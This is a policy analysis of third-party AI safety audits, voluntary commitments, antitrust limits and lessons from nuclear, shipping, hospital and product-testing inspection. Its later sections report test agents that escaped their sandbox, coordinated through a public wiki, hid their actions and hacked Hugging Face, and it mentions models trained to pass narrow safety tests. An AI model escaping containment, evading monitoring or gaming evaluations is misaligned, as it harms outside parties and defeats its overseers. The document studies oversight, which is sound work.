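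**Independence.** Anthropic named Accenture, a consulting company, as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the developers they assess. Accenture would not meet that standard because it already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. OpenAI also considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned it down, according to a report that Zvi cites.

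Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued that six people cannot audit a frontier developer. Anthropic had compared its evaluators to bank examiners, and Krell replied that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners (Global Security Mag, *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in supports his argument. Three outside researchers had six days on site and so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered far less reliable than human researchers (Mother Jones, *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026; the magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI). Six people can still do useful work by checking a few important claims, provided nobody presents the result as an audit of the whole company.

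Zvi notes that none of OpenAI's four assessments checks whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. An assessor with Apollo's assignment could examine every model at Larch and never learn that a manager had approved two releases early. A follow-up by Transluce, planned for early 2027, would partly fill this gap, since OpenAI intends to share how it uses test results in its release decisions. Apollo's four-month assignment should end around March, so outsiders will not know for some time how much these arrangements can reveal.

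### Joint standards and competition law

Many of these arrangements would be easier to judge if the companies used common standards. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that its members want different things from outside assessments and run them differently, and it describes their current practices without prescribing any. But competitors that set standards together or agree to slow development may break competition law.

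On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies behind them. They claim that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (also known as xAI) made an illegal agreement to slow AI development. Amodei had published an essay calling for a slower pace, and the leaders of the other three companies had publicly agreed with him the same day. The plaintiffs argue that slower progress gives subscribers less for their money. Huamani reports that they don't object to a company slowing down by itself.

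American law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The plaintiffs first have to prove that there was an agreement, and public support for the same essay may not be enough. If they do prove it, good intentions may not protect the companies. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from a society of engineers, which had banned competitive bidding, arguing that cheap work would endanger the public. The plaintiffs argue similarly that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

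The legal risk depends on what the companies agree to. If Larch and a rival use the same 500 tests for hidden instructions and publish their results, customers can compare the two agents, which helps competition. If they agree that neither will release a new agent before June, customers lose a choice. An agreement to release only agents that pass the tests falls between these cases. It might protect the public from dangerous products, or it might keep out a smaller competitor that cannot afford the tests.

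Amodei had asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that companies didn't need to wait for an exemption to start giving the public more confidence, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. The Accord then committed its signatories to meet regularly to establish standards. Crowell & Moring warns in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) that this may itself raise antitrust concerns. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, helps lead the president's AI task force. That may make federal action against the signatories less likely, but private plaintiffs can still sue.

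The companies could reduce the risk by letting independent assessors write the tests and by each deciding on its own how to respond to the results. This would not help with a slowdown, because a company that fears losing its lead wants to know that its rivals will slow down too. A law could give it that assurance. If a regulator set minimum safeguards for every developer, as the Commerce Department would under the FRONTIER Act, the companies would not have to agree on them among themselves.

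### Whether pledges lead to laws

Supporters of voluntary commitments argue that they let companies try out practices that legislators later make compulsory. Critics fear that the commitments give legislators an excuse to wait. Earlier pledges lend some support to both views.

In July 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers made commitments at the White House. They promised internal and outside testing of major new models, including for biological and cyber risks. The commitments were to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force, according to the text reproduced in OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward*.

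The companies' record was uneven. FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* reports that after the 2024 election, a reporter asked 16 signatories whether they would keep the commitments under a new president, and only some explicitly said yes. An earlier review by MIT Technology Review had found that companies had made progress on testing and cybersecurity but had more work to do on public reporting and on ways for outsiders to report problems. FedScoop also noted that companies might have made this progress without the pledge.

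Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether a company kept its word. OpenAI had separately pledged at least 20 per cent of its computing resources to safety. Jan Leike, who had worked on safety there, claimed that the company broke this promise, and Altman later reaffirmed the pledge, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. Only OpenAI's own records could show whether the company kept it, and even a numerical pledge is difficult to enforce if outsiders can't check the figure.

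Voluntary practice shaped the law. SB 53 would have been harder to write without the developers' own frameworks to copy, but legislators began with something the companies already did. The 2023 commitments also included outside testing, yet Illinois's law, the first in the United States to require a yearly outside audit of frontier developers, will not apply until January 2028, four and a half years after those commitments. Congress had passed no law on frontier developers by the end of November 2026.

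Nobody can know how quickly legislators would have acted without the pledges. The Accord's signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but only "over time". Trump presented the Accord as a way for companies to police themselves, and his administration has opposed state laws that would do some of that policing. But the FRONTIER Act was already before Congress when the companies signed, and OpenAI has endorsed the bill's requirement for independent audits. The Accord has not stopped the bill, though it gives opponents an easy argument for delay.

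Pledges help legislators most when they leave a public record of what assessors checked, what they found and what the company did about it. METR's review of Anthropic's Risk Report provides this kind of record. The Accord doesn't require one, so companies could meet every deadline and still give Congress little to learn from. A congressional committee could ask each signatory in February for its auditor's name, the terms of the contract and a summary of what the board committee decided. If the companies refused, legislators would have a strong reason to stop waiting and legislate.

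## Industries where one inspection serves regulator, insurer and buyer

Companies that signed the White House Accord will each hire an outside auditor, but no insurer or government buyer has to read the auditor's report. In several older industries, regulators, insurers and buyers all rely on the same inspection. A cargo ship that fails its survey, for example, can lose its permission to sail, its insurance and its customers at once.

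| What is inspected | Who inspects | Who pays | Who receives the result | What can follow | A failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear plants | Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) | Plant owners | Owners' chief executives and their property insurer; federal inspectors may read it | Pressure from other owners, a change in premium, occasionally a shutdown | Davis-Besse, 2002 |
| Ships | Classification societies | The shipowner | The country that registers the ship, insurers, and companies that hire it | Loss of insurance, registration papers and work | The *Erika*, 1999 |
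| US hospitals | The Joint Commission and its competitors | The hospital | Medicare, and many state licensing agencies | Loss of Medicare payments | Serious faults missed in 2000–2002 |
| Electrical goods | Underwriters Laboratories (UL) | The manufacturer | Shops, building inspectors and insurers | No right to use the UL mark | Federal Pacific circuit breakers |
| Cars | Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) | Car insurers | The public | Lost sales | Weak passenger sides, 2016 |

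### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Wallace (2011), a former utility executive, notes in *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)* that American reactors had by then run for a combined 400 years without a major accident, and that utilities cancelled 100 planned plants afterwards. Rising costs and weak electricity demand contributed to the cancellations, but executives concluded that one company's mistake could ruin every company in the industry. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a history of the industry's response, takes its title from this idea.

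A presidential commission told the nuclear power industry to set and police its own standards, and in December 1979 the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter in the 2011 report of the US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, gives the fullest short account of how INPO works. About 20 people inspect each site every two years. A third are permanent staff, and the rest are on loan from other companies in the industry. They spend two weeks on site, watch operators handle simulated emergencies, and grade the plant from 1 (best) to 5.

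Once a year, INPO's president reads out every site's grade to the chief executives of all the nuclear utilities at a closed meeting. An executive whose plant got a 4 has to explain it there. About 40 per cent of sites got a 1, the best grade, and 10 to 15 per cent got a 3 or 4. A 5 leads to a shutdown, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s.

INPO's 2010 budget was $99 million, or about $950,000 for each of the 104 reactors. The amount per reactor is close to the minimum cost of an AAL-2 audit, although INPO's budget also pays for training and other services. INPO matches the industry's salaries, so it can hire people who understand the plants as well as their operators do.

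Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) is a mutual owned by the plant owners it insures. It covers damage to their plants, decontamination costs and income lost when a reactor stops. It provides essentially all the property insurance for American nuclear plants, according to Captive International's *Nuclear power mutual's ratings affirmed* (2024). Sites with top INPO grades pay lower premiums. No owner has tried to leave INPO. One that did would have to show NEIL that it had equivalent oversight, and would probably lose its cover. NEIL also employs nuclear engineers to help its members prevent losses, according to the credit-rating agency AM Best, so it does not depend entirely on INPO.

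This insurance covers the owners' own losses. Other insurers cover claims by the public, and GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991) found that these insurers did not receive INPO's reports. A bad grade therefore raised the price of insuring the reactor but did not directly affect the price of covering public claims. For frontier AI, it would be more important for grades to affect the price of covering public claims, because most of the worst harm would fall on outsiders.

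The regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), licenses the plants and keeps its own inspectors at each one. Under the rules GAO described in 1991, these inspectors had to read INPO's reports and check that the owner had told the NRC about any serious safety problem. The inspectors could not keep copies of the reports or base enforcement on them. INPO argued that publicity would make plant staff less candid, and that owners would start aiming for the legal minimum instead of excellence.

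GAO found no sign that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections, but the NRC had relied on INPO in smaller ways. It carried out ten special inspections of plant management in 1981, then cut the number to between three and six a year because INPO was doing similar work. On about 12 occasions in two years, the NRC decided not to publish a safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately, so the public didn't get the warning.

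INPO also needed the NRC's authority. From December 1984 its inspectors reported serious problems at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania where operators slept on duty. INPO sent letters and more inspectors, but the plant kept running until the NRC ordered it to shut down in March 1987. INPO then convened an industry panel that condemned the owner's plan for restarting, and this pressure from other companies helped to remove several executives.

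INPO's chief executive told the oil spill commission that a typical reactor's output had risen from 63 per cent of its maximum in the 1980s to about 91 per cent. Automatic shutdowns had fallen from about seven a year to none for the average reactor, and workers' radiation exposure had dropped by a factor of six, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*.

INPO may not deserve all the credit. Devanney, a blogger who thinks INPO is far more effective than the NRC, attributes much of the higher output in the 1980s to demand catching up after the industry had built too many plants. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* traces the industry's safety culture to protest movements and tougher regulation. No comparable group of American reactors operated without INPO, so we can't tell from the figures how much each cause contributed.

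They also measure reliability more than the risk of disaster. American reactors have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years since Three Mile Island without another accident on that scale. If the risk per reactor-year had never changed, there would be about a 9 per cent chance of the only such accident falling in the first 400 of the total 4,400 reactor-years. Reactors therefore probably became safer, but a single accident is weak evidence.

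### What everyone missed at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole in the steel lid of the reactor. Boric acid from leaking coolant had eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a thin inner lining, which was not designed to contain the reactor's pressure, was still holding it in.

The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* concluded that the plant, the industry and the NRC could have prevented the damage. Laboratory tests had shown that boric acid could dissolve about four inches of steel a year, but few people at the NRC knew of them, and most assumed the acid would dry into harmless crystals on the hot reactor lid. The plant had put off cutting larger inspection openings for more than a decade, and between 1991 and 2001 it reduced its engineering staff from 218 to 123.

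Reviewers repeatedly came close to finding the problem. The plant's auditors praised the "aggressive cleaning" of the lid although deposits remained on it. Outside reviewers noted the long history of leaks but did not connect the signs. Notes from the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force Meeting* (2002) record that the regional office considered the plant a good performer.

Several layers of review gave less protection than you would expect from their number because the reviewers all made the same mistaken assumption. Similarly, one fault could defeat both safeguards in Larch's safety case. An AI developer's auditor, insurer and regulator could all trust the same test of whether a model deceives its developers.

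INPO later warned utilities that the cause, putting production ahead of safety, might be a wider problem in the industry. The public learned of the warning because someone leaked the confidential report to the New York Times, according to Schaefer (2002) in *Lessons Learned From Davis-Besse*.

### Ships and the *Erika*

Marine insurers in London began a register of ships in 1760 to track which were sound. Classification societies grew out of such registers. Their surveyors check a ship's hull and machinery against the society's technical rules, and many governments let them carry out legally required inspections too. Insurance policies and hire contracts usually require a ship to stay "in class". If the society withdraws a ship's class, the insurance cover ends, so the insurer doesn't have to decide how much to raise the premium after a bad survey.

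The shipowner chooses and pays the classification society. In December 1999 the *Erika*, a 24-year-old tanker carrying heavy fuel oil for the French company Total, broke in two off Brittany and polluted about 400 kilometres of coast. Corrosion had weakened its hull. RINA, an Italian society, had certified the tanker after its owner switched from a French society the year before. Malta had registered the ship, insurers had covered it, and Total had hired it after its own checks. In 2012 France's highest court upheld the convictions of both RINA and Total over the pollution.

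A missed defect is more dangerous when the regulator, insurer and buyer all rely on the same inspection. Suppose a surveyor misses one in ten unsafe ships. If all three rely on that surveyor's certificate, one in ten unsafe ships will get past them, compared with one in 1,000 if each sent its own surveyor and the surveyors' mistakes were independent.

After the *Erika*, the EU tightened its supervision of classification societies, and it can now fine them or withdraw its recognition. Devanney would like nuclear plants to choose among competing inspectors, as shipowners do, provided that insurers accept the inspector. The *Erika* is a reason for caution, because its insurers had accepted RINA. An insurer that covers thousands of ships may find it cheaper to pay for an occasional wreck than to question every certificate.

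### Hospitals and Medicare

Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people, is both an insurer and a very large buyer of hospital care. When Congress created Medicare in 1965, it let hospitals qualify for payment through accreditation by the Joint Commission, a private body founded by associations of doctors and hospitals. (What the hospital industry calls "accreditation" is closer to what ISO calls certification.) Hospitals pay for the inspection. As with FedRAMP, the government relies on a private assessment, but a hospital can ask a state agency to inspect it instead.

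State agencies also reinspect a sample of accredited hospitals, so the government can measure what the private inspectors miss. In 2004 the Government Accountability Office published the results for 500 hospitals. State agencies found serious deficiencies in 157, and the Joint Commission missed them in 123 of the 157, or 78 per cent. Some faults may have developed between the two visits, and the Joint Commission found some that the states overlooked. Even so, a buyer who treated accreditation as proof of compliance would often have been wrong. Medicare could not respond by dropping the Joint Commission, because the commission's status was set by statute until Congress changed the law in 2008.

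Patient outcomes are a better test. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam and colleagues, 2018) compared more than 4 million older patients at about 4,400 hospitals. Among those with common medical conditions, 10.2 per cent died within 30 days at accredited hospitals and 10.6 per cent at hospitals that state agencies had inspected, a difference that did not meet the researchers' threshold for statistical significance. Death rates after surgery were the same, and readmissions were slightly lower at accredited hospitals.

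The study shows that private accreditation brought little or no advantage over a government inspector. It doesn't show that inspection is useless, because every hospital in the study had some form of inspection. California will approve AI assessors from 2028. It could learn as much about them only if it paid for repeat assessments and collected data on what happened to the assessed systems afterwards.

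### Two laboratories with roots in insurance

UL began in 1894 with backing from fire insurers, who paid when faulty wiring burned down a building. Weil argues that UL earned its authority while it answered to the insurers, before manufacturers became its main source of income.

The UL mark can mislead if a manufacturer cheats. Federal Pacific Electric sold millions of circuit breakers with the mark, and some failed to cut the current when a circuit overloaded. A New Jersey court later found that the company had knowingly sold breakers it had not tested to UL's standards. An AI developer could cheat more easily, by giving the assessor one version of a model and customers another.

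IIHS avoids this by buying most of its test cars from dealers, as an ordinary customer would. American car insurers fund the institute jointly, so none of them risks paying to make a customer safer and then losing that customer to a competitor that paid nothing.

Carmakers can still design for the test. In 2012 IIHS began crashing the driver's-side front corner of cars into a barrier, and manufacturers strengthened that corner. In 2016 IIHS crashed seven small SUVs with good ratings on the passenger's side instead, and only one did well enough for a good rating. It began rating the passenger's side the following year. AI developers could make a similarly narrow improvement by training a model to refuse the particular prompts in a public safety test.

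IIHS could also check its ratings against real accidents. By its own analysis, drivers hit from the left were about 70 per cent less likely to die in cars rated good for side impact than in cars rated poor. Some of that difference may come from who buys which car. No AI evaluation is backed by comparable evidence that a better score means less harm.

### Which conditions frontier AI meets

An accident at one utility could also hurt the others. If it would cost each of them $1 billion in cancelled plants, an inspection programme that cut the yearly chance of such an accident by one percentage point would be worth $10 million a year to each. Most utilities in 1979 were regional monopolies, so they could not win a neighbour's customers after its accident.

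AI developers can gain from a rival's accident. If the accident led to regulation that cost Larch $1 billion but also brought it customers worth $2 billion, Larch would be $1 billion better off. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face did not stop investors from putting more than $107 billion into Anthropic a few months later. A disaster that led governments to halt all frontier training would hurt every developer, but companies may not act on that danger until an accident has happened. According to Rees, whom the oil spill commission quotes, each nuclear utility behaved like an "island unto itself" before Three Mile Island.

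A law could create this shared exposure before any accident happens. Weil suggests making every frontier developer pay part of the cost of a catastrophe that any of them causes, much as the Price-Anderson Act does for nuclear reactor operators. If each developer owed up to $5 billion, and a rival had a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe this year, every other developer would face an expected cost of up to $50 million from that rival alone. Developers would then have good reason to pay for inspections of one another. But the rule would also punish careful companies that could not make a rival accept an inspection, so it should give developers the right to inspect one another.

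IIHS can learn from records of millions of crashes, and marine insurers from centuries of wrecks. Nuclear power had few serious accidents, but every plant counted smaller signs of trouble, such as automatic shutdowns, in the same way. Frontier developers could start by counting similar events, such as blocked attempts by models to escape or alerts that staff took too long to answer. They would first have to agree on definitions, and a company that looked harder for problems would seem worse than its rivals until they looked equally hard.

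The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) can inspect a reactor every two years because reactor designs change slowly. Findings about AI systems can become outdated within weeks, as Brundage and colleagues warned, so inspections two years apart could cover only things that change more slowly, such as who can stop a release.

Industry self-governance may need a strong regulator behind it. The Peach Bottom nuclear plant kept running until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) intervened. *Changing Business as Usual* gives two examples of what happened without a strong regulator. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme, which the SEC's chairman ended in 2008, calling it "fundamentally flawed". The Environmental Protection Agency let power companies manage toxic coal ash under their own plan, and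 in 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of the ash.

The European Commission can restrict a dangerous AI model, and the FRONTIER Act would let the US Secretary of Commerce suspend one. Without such a law, a US equivalent of INPO for AI could embarrass a developer's chief executive, but if the company ignored it, there would be no regulator with the power to step in.

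A deeper problem with the nuclear power comparison is that peer inspection helps only if the industry's best practice is safe enough. INPO's inspectors came from well-run plants, so they could bring the worst plants closer to the best. If no developer knows how to control a highly capable model, inspectors borrowed from other developers will compare one inadequate practice with another and may give the least inadequate the top rating. Better inspection can't replace the missing research or a regulator's power to stop a company that has no convincing safety case.

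Peer inspection could still stop a developer from falling far behind its competitors, for example by leaving its model weights poorly guarded. The oil industry's experience suggests that a lobbying group should not run the inspections. The Deepwater Horizon oil spill commission wanted drilling companies to set up a body like INPO, which may not advocate for nuclear power. It wanted the new body to be separate from the American Petroleum Institute, because the institute also lobbied against safety rules. In 2011 the industry put its new safety centre inside the institute anyway.

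For ordinary business agents, IIHS is a better model than INPO because many insurers will cover similar products and will soon learn from frequent small losses whether a test predicts claims. If 20 insurers each paid $500,000 a year, a laboratory would have $10 million to buy agents through ordinary customer accounts, attack them and publish the results. Larch couldn't choose the tester or send it a special version, and the laboratory could change the attacks every year so that Larch couldn't prepare only for the ones it already knew.

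## Where findings fail to pass between institutions

Frontier AI has no shared inspections like those for ships and nuclear plants, so regulators, insurers and buyers each learn about a danger separately, if at all. The best-documented example is from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack and had switched off some of their usual safeguards. Agents running on those models got out of the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face.

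### Who knew about the break-in, and when

A team at OpenAI saw part of the problem about six weeks before the attack. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the team noticed in late May that an agent was using an improvised message board and that agents had reached the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to a hacking test whose agents were using the message board, and advised that the test could continue.

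After the agents crashed the service that supplied their software, responders discovered on 5 July that agents had taken control of it. The responders closed the route the agents had used, and the tests resumed on 7 July. The leaders responsible for the response did not know about the message board or why it mattered. By 8 July agents had found another way out, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems.

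METR, an outside organisation, had already warned of this kind of behaviour in a May report on AI agents that developers use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI helped with the report. It documented 44 incidents in which agents had acted against their users' intentions, some by escaping test environments or hiding what they had done, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. OpenAI's responders could not have learned from this general warning that the agents in this test had a message board, though their own colleagues could have told them.

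Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, one of its customers, asked whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data. On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI to begin stopping the tests, and on 20 July it discovered that the attackers were its own agents. It told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July. By 25 July it had shut down the model mainly responsible.

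OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to investigate, but decided what they could look at. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), the investigation covered the period from 26 June to 13 July. This excluded the late-May warning and a later attack in which agents took over some of OpenAI's own computers. The investigators also could not examine how OpenAI had handled the incident or what it planned to repair. They took no fee but used about $400,000 of free credits to run OpenAI's models.

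The review's terms left open why earlier warnings did not stop the tests, which is the question that matters most to a court or an insurer. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, thought the review had covered "arguably not even the most important parts", according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. OpenAI's own report covers the whole two months, but Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that it omits the instructions researchers gave the agents. An insurer would also need to know what the break-in cost and how often similar ones happen.

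A California official told legislators on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. On 29 August the European Commission sent AI developers its first formal requests for information, including questions about outside evaluations (Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). By early October, California's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI, the Federal Trade Commission was investigating several developers, and attorneys general from 15 states were seeking information about the hack (Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*).

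On 16 November California sued OpenAI under its public nuisance and unfair competition laws, neither of which mentions AI. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major developer has identified (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). The state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The state also wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits, which could matter far more (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

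### When a test harms outsiders

Tests by developers other than OpenAI also harmed outsiders. Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which its Claude models had entered other organisations' live systems. A configuration mistake had left the test environments connected to the internet, and the models got in through weak passwords or pages that required no login, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. Models from Google and Meta also entered other companies' systems during tests (AWP's *Kalifornien verklagt OpenAI wegen Hacking-Attacken*). Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner for technology, included independent organisations that evaluate models among those responsible for such incidents, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

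Security risks complicate the case for more outside testing. To find out what a model can do, testers often switch off its safeguards, so the version they test is more dangerous than the one on sale. If ten laboratories test a model, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of leaving its test environment open to the internet, the chance that at least one does so is nearly 10 per cent.

Laboratories could reduce this risk by sharing a few well-guarded test sites. Schemes that license or register assessors should check whether an assessor can contain what it tests, as well as whether it is competent and independent. When Larch hires a laboratory, the contract should specify who watches the network, who warns anyone the agent attacks, and whose insurance pays.

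### What insurers and buyers never see

California alleges that OpenAI publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents but told investigators about more than 80, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. No court has tested this claim, and the larger figure does not mean 80 successful attacks. If the claim is right, an insurer that relied on the public reports would have known about only about a third of the incidents.

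Regulators may hold useful information that they cannot pass on. Under SB 53, large developers normally send California's Office of Emergency Services, every three months, a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, according to the office's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The office's incident reports to the governor and legislature must leave out trade secrets and anything that would endanger a developer's cybersecurity, according to the law's text on the legal site CounselStack.

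Some of this secrecy keeps useful details from attackers. But knowing the number of escapes and how long staff took to notice them would rarely help an attacker, and an insurer could ask for both figures before offering cover. A large bank could demand the same figures in its contract with Larch, but a small business that buys the agent online probably could not.

### Tests that are too narrow or too late

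The break-in at Hugging Face depended on weaknesses in several places. OpenAI's agents tried to leave their test environment, and flaws in another company's software let them. They then found passwords that Hugging Face users had exposed online and exploited flaws in Hugging Face's software. An assessor who tested only the model would have missed most of these weaknesses. A similar problem arises when a bank connects Larch's agent to payment software that Larch's laboratory has never seen.

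OpenAI was also selling one of the two models, GPT-5.6 Sol, to the public with more safeguards. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its commercial products would have detected the attack. If so, an insurer that had read only an assessment of the commercial version would have learned little about the danger the same model posed inside OpenAI's test environment.

Audits may also come at the wrong time. Agents had got onto the internet by 26 May, and the attack on Hugging Face ended 48 days later. A yearly audit on a random date would have had a 13 per cent chance of falling within those 48 days, and a quarterly audit about a 53 per cent chance. Even a well-timed audit could have gone out of date within a day, since an auditor who approved OpenAI's repairs on 7 July would have been wrong by 8 July.

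Continuous monitoring can catch such changes. OpenAI's monitoring had raised alerts on 27 June and 5 July, but part of the problem was how people responded to them. A yearly audit could check who reads an alert, who else they must tell and who can stop a test. The auditor could also send a false alert and see who responds.

### Smaller harms and people without a contract

Between 11 May and 2 July, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used DseWiki, a German wiki written by software developers, as a noticeboard. Four researchers counted 14,666 changes to 4,584 pages, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026). At five minutes a page, checking and restoring them would take a volunteer about 380 hours.

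This does real harm to the people who run the site, but far less than California's law requires for a risk to count as catastrophic. Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover the incident. Running a free website also gives them no contract under which they could demand OpenAI's test results. The volunteers could sue, but they would need money and evidence, and most of the evidence would be in OpenAI's logs.

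California requires companies to disclose when hackers steal their data, but no law in force in July required developers to tell the public when their own agents did the hacking, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. OpenAI has since asked California to make developers monitor models in training or testing for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information (Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). That requirement would cover the attack on Hugging Face but might not cover the changes to DseWiki, whose pages were already public. A duty to notify anyone whose system an agent has entered or altered without permission would cover both.

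Other everyday harms fall outside the audits that frontier laws require. At least eight states have sued OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT harms children, gives dangerous medical advice or encourages paranoia. A developer could fully follow its framework for catastrophic risk and still have these problems. An insurer deciding whether to cover bad medical advice learns almost nothing from a test of whether the model can help make a weapon.

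### One incident in Sacramento and Brussels

The European Commission did learn of the same break-in that fell below California's reporting threshold. Commission officials said OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about their incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

It is less clear what the Commission can do about it. Some lawyers think the EU's AI Act does not apply to models still in testing. A Commission official replied that it does apply if a model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The companies could challenge that interpretation in court. By early November the Commission had asked for information but not announced any finding that either company broke the Act.

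On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions, including how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen said the Commission had received incident reports but lacked an overall picture, and had learned of some incidents from the press. She also said the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

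California can accept a report made under an equivalent federal rule in place of one under SB 53, but not one made under a foreign rule. A report to the EU therefore does not satisfy a duty to report to California, even if it contains the same facts.

### Where findings pass and where they stop

The table below shows who passes findings to whom, for a frontier developer that sells in both the United States and the EU. "Not at all" means no one passes the finding on under the laws or usual contracts discussed so far, though anyone can read what a company publishes.

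| Who has the finding | To regulators | To insurers | To buyers | To developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | By law within the EU; not at all between the EU and California | Not at all | Not at all | By law, as a request or an order |
| Insurer | Not at all | Not at all | By contract, but usually only proof of cover | By contract, as a condition of cover |
| Buyer | Not at all | By contract, if the buyer's own policy requires it | By law for the security of US federal cloud services; otherwise not at all | By contract, as a failed acceptance test or a demand for repairs |
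| Developer | By law, for some incidents and risk assessments | By contract, in answer to the insurer's questions | By contract, as test results or notice of a problem | Not at all, unless they choose to share |

Regulators, insurers and buyers mostly hear from the developer and rarely from one another. A developer could tell a regulator about 80 incidents, an insurer about the 30 its form asks for and a buyer about none, without lying to any of them. None of the three could easily find out that the others had been told something different.

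### Ways to pass findings on

METR and Redwood's investigation produced a private report for OpenAI and a public version. The private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, and OpenAI limited the public version to 30. The public version also states whether OpenAI removed anything important that the investigators could not at least describe. A third version, with a level of detail between the two, could let insurers and large buyers read about failures under a confidentiality agreement. Producing it would take little extra work, since the assessor has already done the investigation. But a developer facing lawsuits may resist sharing the findings with anyone else, and an insurer could later use what it read to dispute a claim.

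**A shared database of incidents and claims.** METR wants developers to keep systematic records of incidents, and independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones. If insurers added their claims to the same records, they could learn which findings predict losses. The database should also record how many test runs each company checked, so that companies don't look worse for checking more. Anthropic found three incidents in 140,000 runs, or about one in 47,000. A rival that checked only 1,000 runs and found none could truthfully report zero incidents, but by the rule of three, its true rate could be as high as one in 333, which is 140 times the rate Anthropic found.

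If a law had required OpenAI to tell regulators within 72 hours that agents had reached the internet without permission, the report would have been due around 29 May, six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The law would also have given somebody at OpenAI a reason to collect such warnings, and collecting them might have helped more than the report itself.

A regulator also needs enough staff to understand what it receives, as the Commission's lack of an overall picture suggests. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, lists how to sort incident reports among the important early choices in implementing SB 53. The duty to report should depend on events in the developer's own logs, such as an unauthorised connection, whether or not an outsider is present. If it depended on an assessor's opinion, developers would have reason to hire less candid assessors.

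METR and Redwood's investigators worried that bad publicity from their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate. They acknowledged that this influenced how they drafted and edited the report, although they stand by their conclusions. If a company had to let investigators in after a serious incident, it could not punish them for candour by refusing to invite them again.

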